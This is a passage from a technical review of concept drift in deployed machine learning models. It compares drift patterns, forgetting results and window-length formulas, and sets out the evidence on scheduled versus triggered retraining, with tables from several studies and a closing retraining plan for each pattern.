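| KLDA | 51.84 | 52.06 | 53.21 | 65.78 | 64.38 | 69.60 |
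| Their method | 61.23 | 61.05 | 67.24 | 72.58 | 68.69 | 76.83 |

Accuracy is highest under random drift in all ten comparisons, by 1.2 to 7.4 points over the better of the other two patterns. Periodic drift has higher accuracy than gradual drift in six comparisons and lower accuracy in four, and the two always differ by less than a point on the clothing pictures.

Random drift probably leads because a random draw from four rotations leaves the data unchanged a quarter of the time, though Peng and colleagues did not test this. Twelve blocks of 100 rounds allow 11 switches. On average, 2.75 of these would change nothing under random drift, whereas gradual drift changes the rotation every time. Periodic drift does too if p = 0, but Peng and colleagues give no value of p for these tables.

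This effect is large enough to explain the lead. Suppose accuracy falls by 40 points right after each real change, and the average weights accuracy before and after each switch equally. Each switch without a change then raises the average by 40/(2 × 11), or about 1.8 points, so 2.75 such switches raise it by 5 points. A flattening error curve would produce the same lead, because the mean rotation is 90 degrees under both random and gradual drift.

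Chance could also have made the lead larger or smaller than usual. The number of unchanged switches has a standard deviation of 1.4, which corresponds to 2.6 points of average accuracy in this example. If all the runs used the same random sequence, this chance effect is common to all ten comparisons, so they are not independent confirmations. Reporting accuracy only for switches that changed the rotation would show whether random drift has any advantage other than sometimes leaving the data unchanged.

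These tables contradict a general warning that random drift is the most harmful pattern. They are consistent with the result that random drift is worse at small p, because that result involves more distributions.

### What the model remembers from earlier data

The order of the data can also affect how much a model forgets. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) studies a linear model that learns one task after another, such as detecting pedestrians in a series of countries. The model trains fully on each task without access to the others. Forgetting here means the model's average squared error on the tasks it has already seen.

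In the setting Evron and colleagues study, forgetting after k rounds of training on T tasks in a fixed cycle is at most T²d/k, where d is the number of inputs to the model. In random order, expected forgetting is at most d/k, which is 16 times lower with four tasks. This lower limit doesn't prove that random order is always better. For cycles of at least three tasks, they prove only that worst-case forgetting is at least of order T²/k, so the worst case may be well below T²d/k when the model has many inputs.

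Random order helps even when the model never revisits a task. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) proves that expected forgetting also shrinks towards zero when the model sees many tasks once each in random order.

Large differences between successive tasks can even be useful. In a model with two weights, the perfect solutions to each task may form a line, and the point where two lines cross solves both tasks. Training on a task moves the model to the nearest point on that task's line. If the lines meet at an angle θ, each switch between tasks multiplies the distance to the crossing point by cos θ. After ten switches, 86% of the distance remains at an angle of 10 degrees, but only 0.1% at 60 degrees.

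In *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*, Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by always choosing a very dissimilar task next. The average loss over all tasks fell faster than with random ordering, both on artificial regression data and in image classification with a linear model on fixed features. But they constructed collections of tasks for which this ordering fails badly if each task appears only once.

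All three papers study the loss on a fixed set of tasks, whereas Peng and colleagues measure errors on the current and next distributions. The three papers' proofs also assume that one model can solve every task, which rules out conflicting labels such as those in the moving-circle data. Still, better memory of earlier rotations could be a second reason for the higher accuracy under random drift. Networks trained on upright images lose even more accuracy on rotated CIFAR-10 pictures than on rotated digits, according to *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Rotational Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, so better memory could recover a lot of accuracy.

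### The same images in a different order

In experiments with models that adapt to unlabelled images, the effect of a drift pattern depends on the training method. *Robust Mean Teacher for Continual and Gradual Test-Time Adaptation* (2022) compares two streams of damaged photographs. In the abrupt stream, each of 15 kinds of damage appears at the highest of five severity levels. In the gradual stream, each kind rises from the lowest level to the highest and then falls back. The table gives the error in per cent at the highest level in both streams.

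| Method | ImageNet-C, abrupt | ImageNet-C, gradual | CIFAR-100-C, abrupt | CIFAR-100-C, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 82.0 | 82.0 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| CoTTA | 62.7 | 43.1 | 32.5 | 28.3 |
| TENT | 62.6 | 58.9 | 60.9 | 75.9 |

The frozen model's error is the same in both streams, because its answer to an image doesn't depend on the images before it. CoTTA, which learns from labels produced by a slowly changing copy of the model, does much better on the gradual stream. TENT trains the model to be more certain of its own predictions. On CIFAR-100-C its mistakes build up, and the gradual stream makes them worse.

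The gradual stream has nine stages for each kind of damage instead of one. If the stages are equally long, each method also has many more images to learn from, so part of the difference may come from the stream's length. Order makes no difference to BN-1, a simpler method that only recalculates the network's normalisation statistics (the averages and spreads it uses to rescale its features) from each new batch. Its error is 68.6% on ImageNet-C and 35.4% on CIFAR-100-C in both streams.

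### When the differences between patterns widen

The differences between patterns widen with distance only under certain conditions. Suppose that error rises in a straight line with distance. The difference between two patterns is then

slope of the line × size of one step × difference in mean jump (in steps).

The difference in average error between two drift patterns grows in proportion to the step size if their mean jumps differ. It stays at zero if their mean jumps are equal, as they are for random and gradual drift among five distributions arranged in a row.

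However, error can't keep rising linearly with the length of a jump. Once jumps are long enough that they all cause about the same error, their length no longer matters, and the pattern with less frequent jumps has the lower average error.

The two Gaussian classes from the earlier examples show both effects. Suppose there are ten distributions in a row, each with both classes shifted one step further up than in the last. After every slot, retraining puts the threshold at the best position for the latest distribution. The error before a change is always 15.9%, and the table shows how many percentage points the change adds on average.

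| Size of one step (standard deviations) | Random | Gradual | Random minus gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 17.8 | 6.0 | 11.8 |
| 1 | 25.0 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 29.3 | 27.1 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 30.7 | 34.1 | −3.4 |

The difference in average error between gradual and random drift widens up to a step of about 1, then shrinks and changes sign. At a step of 4, almost any move pushes the error close to 50%. Gradual drift always moves, but random drift doesn't move a tenth of the time, so it adds a tenth less error.

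Peng and colleagues say the drift pattern matters more when the data moves further. In this example, that is right for small steps. For very large steps, knowing how often the data changes helps an operator more than knowing where it goes next. Quarter turns of an image are probably large steps in this sense, which would fit the higher accuracy under random drift in the rotation experiments.

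## Choosing when to retrain and on which data

The newest examples are not always the best ones for retraining a model. The best choice depends on the drift pattern, so an operator should identify that pattern from past data before choosing a training set or a retraining schedule.

### Reading the pattern from past data

The operator divides the history into periods of equal length, draws the same number of examples from each, and uses the same measure to compute the distance between every pair of periods. Two years of monthly data give 276 distances.

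A quick summary is the average distance at each lag, which is the number of periods separating a pair. The table gives invented examples with eight periods and one feature whose mean changes while its spread stays the same. The distance is the difference between the means.

| Pattern | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 | Lag 4 | Lag 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual (the mean rises by 1 each period) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
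| Periodic (the means are 0, 1, 2, 1 and repeat) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Random (independent Gaussian means, expected values) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Abrupt (the mean jumps from 0 to 3 halfway) | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Periodic drift shows up as a return to zero after a full cycle, and random drift as a flat row. Gradual and abrupt drift look alike here, because pairs of periods further apart in time are more likely to straddle the jump. The operator has to look at the individual pairs to distinguish them. In the abrupt example, the first four periods are identical, the last four are identical, and every pair that straddles the jump differs by 3.

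Real distances never quite reach zero, so they need to be compared with the same random-split baseline as before. When there is a slow trend as well as a seasonal cycle, the distance dips every twelve months, but less each year. A repeat can only show once the history covers at least two full cycles. If each period's distribution were picked at random from four, the chance that four periods exactly repeat the previous four would be 1 in 256, so a second full cycle is already good evidence of a real pattern.

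If past periods have labels, the operator can look for the same patterns in a time matrix with one model per period. This matrix also captures changes in the labelling rule.

### The best window under gradual drift

Under gradual drift, the usual choice is to train on the n most recent examples. A small n leaves the model exposed to chance, while a large n brings in outdated examples. Sampling error shrinks roughly as 1/√n. If the distribution moves by at most Δ from one example to the next, the oldest example is up to nΔ away from the present, so staleness grows in proportion to n. With all constants set to 1,

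error above the best possible ≈ 1/√n + nΔ.

Setting the derivative to zero gives ½ n^(−3/2) = Δ, and therefore

n = (2Δ)^(−2/3), with error 1.5 × (2Δ)^(1/3).

| Drift per example (Δ) | Best window (n) | Sampling error | Staleness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 63 | 0.126 | 0.063 | 0.19 |
| 0.0001 | 292 | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.088 |

If drift is ten times slower, the best window is 4.6 times as long, but the error only halves. At the best window, sampling error is always twice the error from stale data.

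Mohri and Muñoz Medina prove a bound of this form, where Δ is the largest labelled discrepancy between successive distributions. Their window also grows with the cube root of d, the VC dimension (a measure of how rich the class of models is), and the error grows as (dΔ)^(1/3). They credit Long with an earlier bound of the same order for the L1 distance, and Barve and Long with the proof that it is tight.

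The exact window length matters little. A window twice the best length raises the total error by 14%, and a window half the best length raises it by 11%. Being off by a factor of ten raises the error much more, especially when the window is too long. A window ten times the best length gives 3.5 times the minimum error.

The simple formula is much more reliable for choosing a window than for predicting the error. Suppose the two Gaussian classes from the earlier examples both drift upwards by 0.001 standard deviations per example, and each retraining puts the threshold halfway between the class averages of the last n examples. The threshold lags by about n/2 steps and has a sampling variance of 1/n, so its mean squared error is (0.001n/2)² + 1/n, which is smallest at n = 126. With Δ set to the total variation per step (0.0004), the simple formula gives n = 116, which is close. But it gives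 an extra error of 14 percentage points. The true figure is about 0.14 points, because a threshold close to its best position causes very few additional mistakes.

### Choosing a window when the rate of drift is unknown

Operators rarely know Δ. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, show how to choose a window without estimating it:

1. Start with r = 1.
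2. For every model in the class, compare its average loss on the last r examples with its average loss on the last 2r. Take the largest difference.
3. If the difference is no larger than a threshold based on sampling error, double r and repeat.
4. Otherwise stop and train on the last r examples.

With high probability, the resulting error is provably within a constant factor of the best guarantee available to someone who knew the drift in advance. If there is no drift, the window keeps doubling until it covers more than half of the data.

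The theorem's constants are too conservative for direct use. The last 2r examples include the last r, so their averages can differ by at most 0.5, even if the model went from always right to always wrong. With both constants set to 1 and an allowed failure probability of 5%, the threshold is 0.54 at r = 2,048 and 0.38 at r = 4,096. So if enough data exists, the procedure can't choose a window shorter than 4,096 examples, whereas the best window for Δ = 0.001 was 63.

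In practice, an operator can set aside the latest labelled examples, train models on the 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on examples just before them, and choose the window length that gives the lowest error on the examples set aside. The operator then trains the final model on a window of that length that includes the latest examples. Trying only doubled lengths adds little error, because the error changes slowly around the best length.

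### Which old data to keep

The recent window can be a poor choice under the other patterns. The next table shows the mean squared error of a model that predicts the next month's value of a single number that changes monthly. Each month's data is enough to measure that month's value exactly.

| How the number changes | Use last month | Average the last 12 months | Use the same month last year |
|---|---|---|---|
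| Gradual: rises by 0.1 a month | 0.01 | 0.42 | 1.44 |
| Periodic: yearly sine wave with variance 1 | 0.27 | 1 | 0 |
| Random: independent draws with variance 1 | 2 | 1.08 | 2 |
| Abrupt: one jump of 2, six months ago | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Under random drift, the latest month is no better a guide to the next one than any earlier month. A model trained only on the latest month is affected by that month's random deviation as well as the next month's. Training on many months averages out most of the deviation in the training data.

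Jeong and colleagues derive this result for general models. They treat each period's distribution as a random disturbance of a common parent and ask how much weight each of the last K periods should have in training. If data is plentiful and successive disturbances follow a simple autoregressive process with correlation φ, then for large K

weight of the latest period = φ + (1 − φ)/K, and weight of every other period = (1 − φ)/K.

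With φ = 0.6 and K = 10, the latest period gets 64% of the weight and each of the others gets 4%. With φ = 0, all periods get equal weight. Weighting each example equally is also best when sampling error dominates, whatever the correlation. A slightly more complex process gives weights that decay exponentially with age, a common rule of thumb in finance.

They tested the weighting on the yearbook portraits by refitting the last layer of networks trained on portraits from before 1970. Accuracy on later portraits rose for 10 of 11 training methods, for example from 80.9% to 84.0% for ordinary training. The comparison doesn't include refitting on equally weighted years, so the refitting itself may account for part of the gain. When they predicted stock market volatility, their estimated weights did better than equal weights or using only the last ten weeks, but no better than ordinary exponential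 weights.

Pooling works only if one model can fit all the pooled distributions, which the conflicting labels in the moving-circle data rule out.

When drift is periodic, operators need to store past examples by their place in the cycle. Mixing these examples into new training data, known as replay, counters the forgetting that occurs when a model trains on one season after another. It also lets operators prepare for a season before it arrives. For example, a shop could retrain in October on data from previous Decembers and install the model on 1 December.

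If the labelling rule stays the same all year, one model trained on data balanced across the seasons can serve all of them. If the rule changes with the season, the operator needs a separate model for each season or the date as an input. A slow trend on top of the seasonal cycle makes older data gradually less useful, so last December's examples should count for more than those from five years ago.

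### Starting again after an abrupt change

After a lasting break, old data may still be useful for a short time. With the same unit constants as before, a model trained on n new examples has a sampling error of about 1/√n, while one trained mostly on plentiful old data has a staleness equal to the drift distance D. Training on only the new data is better once 1/√n falls below D, which means once n exceeds 1/D². That threshold is 4 new examples for a distance of 0.5, 100 for 0.1 and 2,500 for 0.02.

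Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai (2026), in *When to Retrain After Drift*, study how long to wait for new data after a drift alarm. Retraining too early produces an unstable model, but waiting too long leaves the outdated one in service. They propose a test called CALIPER, which works on time series and needs neither the deployed model nor any trial retraining.

The test predicts each new reading from earlier readings taken since the alarm, using a simple linear regression. The regression gives more weight to moments when the system was in a similar state, and a parameter θ controls how strongly. CALIPER approves retraining when two conditions hold:

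- The similar moments are numerous enough. The test measures this by the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each earlier moment. Ten moments with weight 1 and ninety with weight 0 count as ten.
- The accumulated prediction error never rises as θ increases. This suggests that the new data already covers the system's behaviour densely enough for similar states to predict similar outcomes.

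Fujiwara and colleagues compared CALIPER with fixed waits of 128, 512 and 2,048 readings on motion capture, a simulated chemical plant, car sensors and chaotic systems. No fixed wait was reliable. For one type of neural network, for example, waiting for 512 readings gave the best accuracy on the chemical plant and the worst on motion capture. CALIPER usually came close to the best fixed wait without tuning for each data set.

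The method requires each reading to depend on the one before, so it doesn't work for unrelated photographs. For those, an operator can train small trial models on growing amounts of new data and replace the old model once a trial model beats it on held-out new examples.

### Scheduled and triggered retraining

Dasari ran the largest controlled comparison of retraining rules, with 3,933 simulations. Each used an artificial stream of 10,000 examples with ten features, and the labelling rule changed after example 5,000. It changed abruptly, shifted gradually to a new rule over 1,000 examples, or switched between two rules every 1,000 examples ("recurring" drift). The model was a logistic regression, and each run allowed at most 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. A new model entered service 11, 105 or 520 examples after the request, and no other retraining could start until then.

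Dasari compared three rules for when to retrain with never retraining. The scheduled rule retrained at equal intervals. The threshold rule retrained when the error over the last 200 predictions exceeded 27%. The third rule used ADWIN, a standard detector that signals when the error rates in two parts of a recent window differ by more than expected by chance. The table shows percentage accuracy after the drift for models that were not updated between retrainings.

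| Rule | Abrupt | Gradual | Recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled | 70.3 | 71.2 | 56.0 |
| Error threshold | 61.8 | 61.4 | 60.1 |
| ADWIN | 61.4 | 55.2 | 57.8 |
| Never | 48.9 | 50.1 | 52.5 |

Scheduled retraining beat the two triggers by 8.6 and 9.0 points under abrupt drift, and by 9.8 and 16.0 points under gradual drift. All four differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Under recurring drift, the schedule was 4.1 points behind the error threshold, but not significantly so (p = 0.14). The schedule also had the highest overall average on two real data sets, network intrusions and loan defaults, though with only three streams from each.

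These results are stronger evidence against Dasari's trigger settings than against triggering in general. The threshold rule failed because it used up its retrainings on false alarms, and at the shortest delay it had none left when the drift began. Dasari attributes this to noise, and a short calculation supports that. The normal error before the drift was 23.8%. An average over 200 predictions has a standard deviation of √(0.238 × 0.762/200), or 3.0 points, so the 27% trigger was only about one standard deviation above normal. The first 5,000 examples contain 25 separate windows of 200, and the chance that at least one of them exceeds 27% is about 98%.

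A trigger at 35% error, the highest value Dasari tried during calibration, would have been 3.7 standard deviations above normal but still far below the 51% error of an outdated model after the abrupt drift.

The effect of delay supports this reading. Under abrupt drift, lengthening the delay from 11 to 520 examples raised the threshold rule's accuracy from 49.3% to 71.7%, because the ban on overlapping retrainings kept it from wasting its retraining budget early. The schedule's accuracy fell by less than a percentage point over the same range, so the two rules were about equally accurate at the longest delay. An operator can get the same protection without a slow pipeline by setting a minimum time between retrainings.

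ADWIN, by contrast, used only 30% of its budget under gradual drift, because the error rose too slowly for neighbouring parts of the window to differ clearly.

The schedule's weak result under recurring drift may be partly due to timing. With budgets of 5 and 10, the schedule retrains every 2,000 and 1,000 examples respectively, and the labelling rule switches every 1,000. If both count from the start of the stream, every retraining after the midpoint falls on a switch, so the new model is trained only on data from before the switch. Shifting the schedule by a few hundred examples could change the result. None of the retraining rules kept the model for the earlier labelling rule. Because only two labelling rules alternate, an operator could store a model for each and swap them without using any of the retraining budget.

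### Updating after every example

Dasari repeated the experiments with a model that also made a small adjustment after every labelled example. The choice of retraining rule then made almost no difference. None of 54 comparisons met the standard for a practical difference, which required more than 2 percentage points and a moderate effect size. Nine showed statistically significant differences, but all were smaller than 1.5 points. The table gives accuracy after the drift, averaged over the three drift patterns.

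| Data | Frozen, never retrained (%) | Frozen, scheduled retraining (%) | Updated on every example, never retrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 50.5 | 65.8 | 77.4 |
| Network intrusions | 28.7 | 84.4 | 96.0 |
| Loan defaults | 48.9 | 70.4 | 71.5 |

Continuous updating clearly beat scheduled retraining on the first two data sets, but on the loan data scheduled retraining came within about a point of it. In the experiment, each label arrived immediately after the prediction, which is unrealistic for loans. Dasari names label delay as a priority for further work.

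Fujiwara and colleagues got much worse results from continuously updating neural networks on time series. On motion capture data, one network had a mean squared error of 412.6 with continuous updates and 7.1 when CALIPER timed its retraining. So large a gap suggests the updates became unstable, which a smaller learning rate might have prevented. A transformer on the car data did slightly better with continuous updates (1.87, compared with 1.95 to 2.07). Dasari's finding therefore holds for a simple linear model with prompt labels. For a deep network, an operator would first have to test on past data whether updating or retraining works better, and keep a frozen copy to fall back on.

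### Triggers that need no labels

When labels arrive late, the decision to retrain has to be based on the inputs. Shikhman (*Entropy-Triggered Retraining as Nonequilibrium Entropy Production in Deployed Machine Learning Systems*, 2026) estimates the KL divergence between current inputs and those at the last retraining, and retrains when the divergence rises well above its recent average. The table compares this method with retraining at every step. The loss is log loss, where lower is better and a model that always predicts 50% scores 0.693.

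| Data | Loss, retraining every step | Loss, triggered | Share of retrainings used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.559 | 0.561 | 15% |
| Stock index | 0.698 | 0.702 | 2.0% |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.646 | 0.638 | 2.7% |
| Heartbeats | 0.129 | 0.322 | 1.5% |

The stock index result is not evidence for or against retraining, because both models did worse than a constant guess of 50%. On the heartbeat data, triggered retraining more than doubled the loss. Shikhman attributes this to a change in how signals relate to diagnoses while the overall mix of signals stayed similar.

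The trigger can also miss gradual drift. It divides the gap between the current distance and its moving average by a moving estimate of the typical gap, and it fires when this score exceeds 2. If the distance climbs steadily, the average follows at a constant gap, the estimate of the typical gap grows to match, and the score settles at 1 or below, so only noise can set off the trigger. Comparing the distance with a fixed baseline from the old period avoids this.

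In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result for Android malware. They sorted samples from five malware families by date into batches of 50, then compared retraining on every batch with retraining only when one of three label-free detectors signalled drift. Triggered retraining was almost as accurate and needed far fewer new models.

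Their design leaves out much of the practical difficulty of retraining. Each new model trains on part of a batch and is used on the rest of the same batch, so there is no deployment delay. They also tuned every model's settings on its own test examples, and they describe the results as an upper bound on performance. This tuning favours retraining on every batch, because every test batch then has a model tuned to it.

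The malware study and Shikhman compared a trigger with retraining at every opportunity and found that most retrainings were unnecessary. This doesn't contradict Dasari, who gave the schedule and the triggers the same budget. In the other two studies, a schedule with as few retrainings as the triggers used might have done equally well. An operator should compare triggers with such a schedule before paying for a detector.

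### Cost and delay

For steady drift, a simple calculation gives the best interval between retrainings. Suppose each retraining costs c, and the daily cost of the model's additional errors grows by g for every day since the last retraining. With an interval of T days, the average daily cost is

c/T + gT/2,

which is lowest at T = √(2c/g). If a model makes 1,000 predictions a day, each mistake costs $2, and the error rises by 0.05 percentage points a day, then g is $1. With retraining at $450, the best interval is 30 days and the average cost is $30 a day. Retraining that costs four times as much should happen half as often.

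A delay of L days between collecting the data and installing the model adds gL to the daily cost, here $5 a day for a delay of five days. Retraining more often can't remove this cost. According to Dasari, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues formalised the choice between retraining and keeping a model in 2025 as a series of decisions under uncertainty. Dasari notes that such work mostly treats a new model as available immediately.

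Delay can also reduce the number of retrainings. If each retraining must finish before the next can start, a schedule with interval P and delay L retrains every P × ⌈L/P⌉ steps, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. In Dasari's simulations, a delay of 520 with an interval of 500 meant retraining every 1,000 examples, so only 10 of the 20 planned retrainings took place. Starting each one as soon as the last had finished would have allowed 19.

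Under random drift, a long delay can make retraining on the latest data pointless. If the distribution has a 10% chance of changing each day, and collecting data and training take eight days, there is only a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that the distribution hasn't changed by the time the new model is ready. This is another reason to train on a broad pool of data.

Faster hardware shortens the delay but costs more to run. In the cost model that Peng and colleagues use for federated learning, doubling a client's processing speed halves its computing time but quadruples the operating cost of that computation, and it doesn't shorten the time for sending the model back and forth. The server must also wait for the slowest client in every round, so a client that finishes early adds cost without saving time, and the cheapest arrangement has all clients finish together.

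### The training method of Peng and colleagues

Peng and colleagues also propose a retraining method meant to soften the next drop in accuracy. It adds to the ordinary training loss a penalty on the KL divergence, in both directions, between the network's features for current data and its features for data from the previous distribution. It also adds random noise to the loss, intended to reduce how much the model depends on any single example.

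The penalty makes sense when the inputs change but their labels don't. A shirt rotated by 90 degrees is still a shirt, so a network that gives both images similar features should be more accurate on the next rotation. If the labelling rule changes, similar features could do harm, because the network would need to give the same input a different label.

The formulas in the 2025 preprint do not produce this effect. They estimate the two divergences from a batch of current features z and previous features z′ as

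KL(current‖previous) ≈ average of [log P(z) − log P′(z′)],

KL(previous‖current) ≈ average of [log P′(z′) − log P(z)],

where P and P′ are the fitted densities of current and previous features. The second expression is the first with its sign reversed. Since both have the same weight in the loss, they cancel exactly. (A correct estimate would evaluate both densities at the same features.) The noise term does not depend on the network's weights, so it has no effect on the gradient either. What remains is ordinary training on the current data.

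The method nevertheless beat the best of the four alternatives by 3.3 to 12.0 points in the rotation experiments, so the code presumably differs from the formulas. Anyone using the method should work from the code and remove components one at a time to see which produces the gain.

The same method, with the same settings, ranked first under periodic, gradual and random drift, so these experiments don't show that operators need a different training method for each pattern. Peng and colleagues leave adapting retraining to the drift pattern for future work. The argument for using the pattern is that it can help operators choose when to retrain and on which data.

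### A retraining plan for each pattern

The table assumes that the operator also labels a small random sample regularly.

| Pattern | Sign in past data | Training data | When to retrain | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Distance grows steadily with lag | A recent window, with its length chosen on the latest labelled examples | On a schedule set by drift rate and cost | A detector that compares only neighbouring periods never fires |
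| Periodic | Distance falls again after each full cycle | Stored examples from the coming phase of the cycle, with more weight on recent cycles | By the calendar, before the phase begins | The new model learns the season that has just ended |
| Random | Distance is about the same at every lag | A broad pool of past periods with similar weights | Occasionally, and when new data is far from every stored period | The operator chases the latest jump and the data moves again |
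| Abrupt | Two blocks, each similar within itself | Data from after the change, once there is enough of it | After an alarm that labelled examples confirm, with a minimum gap between retrainings | False alarms use up the budget, or retraining starts with too few new examples |
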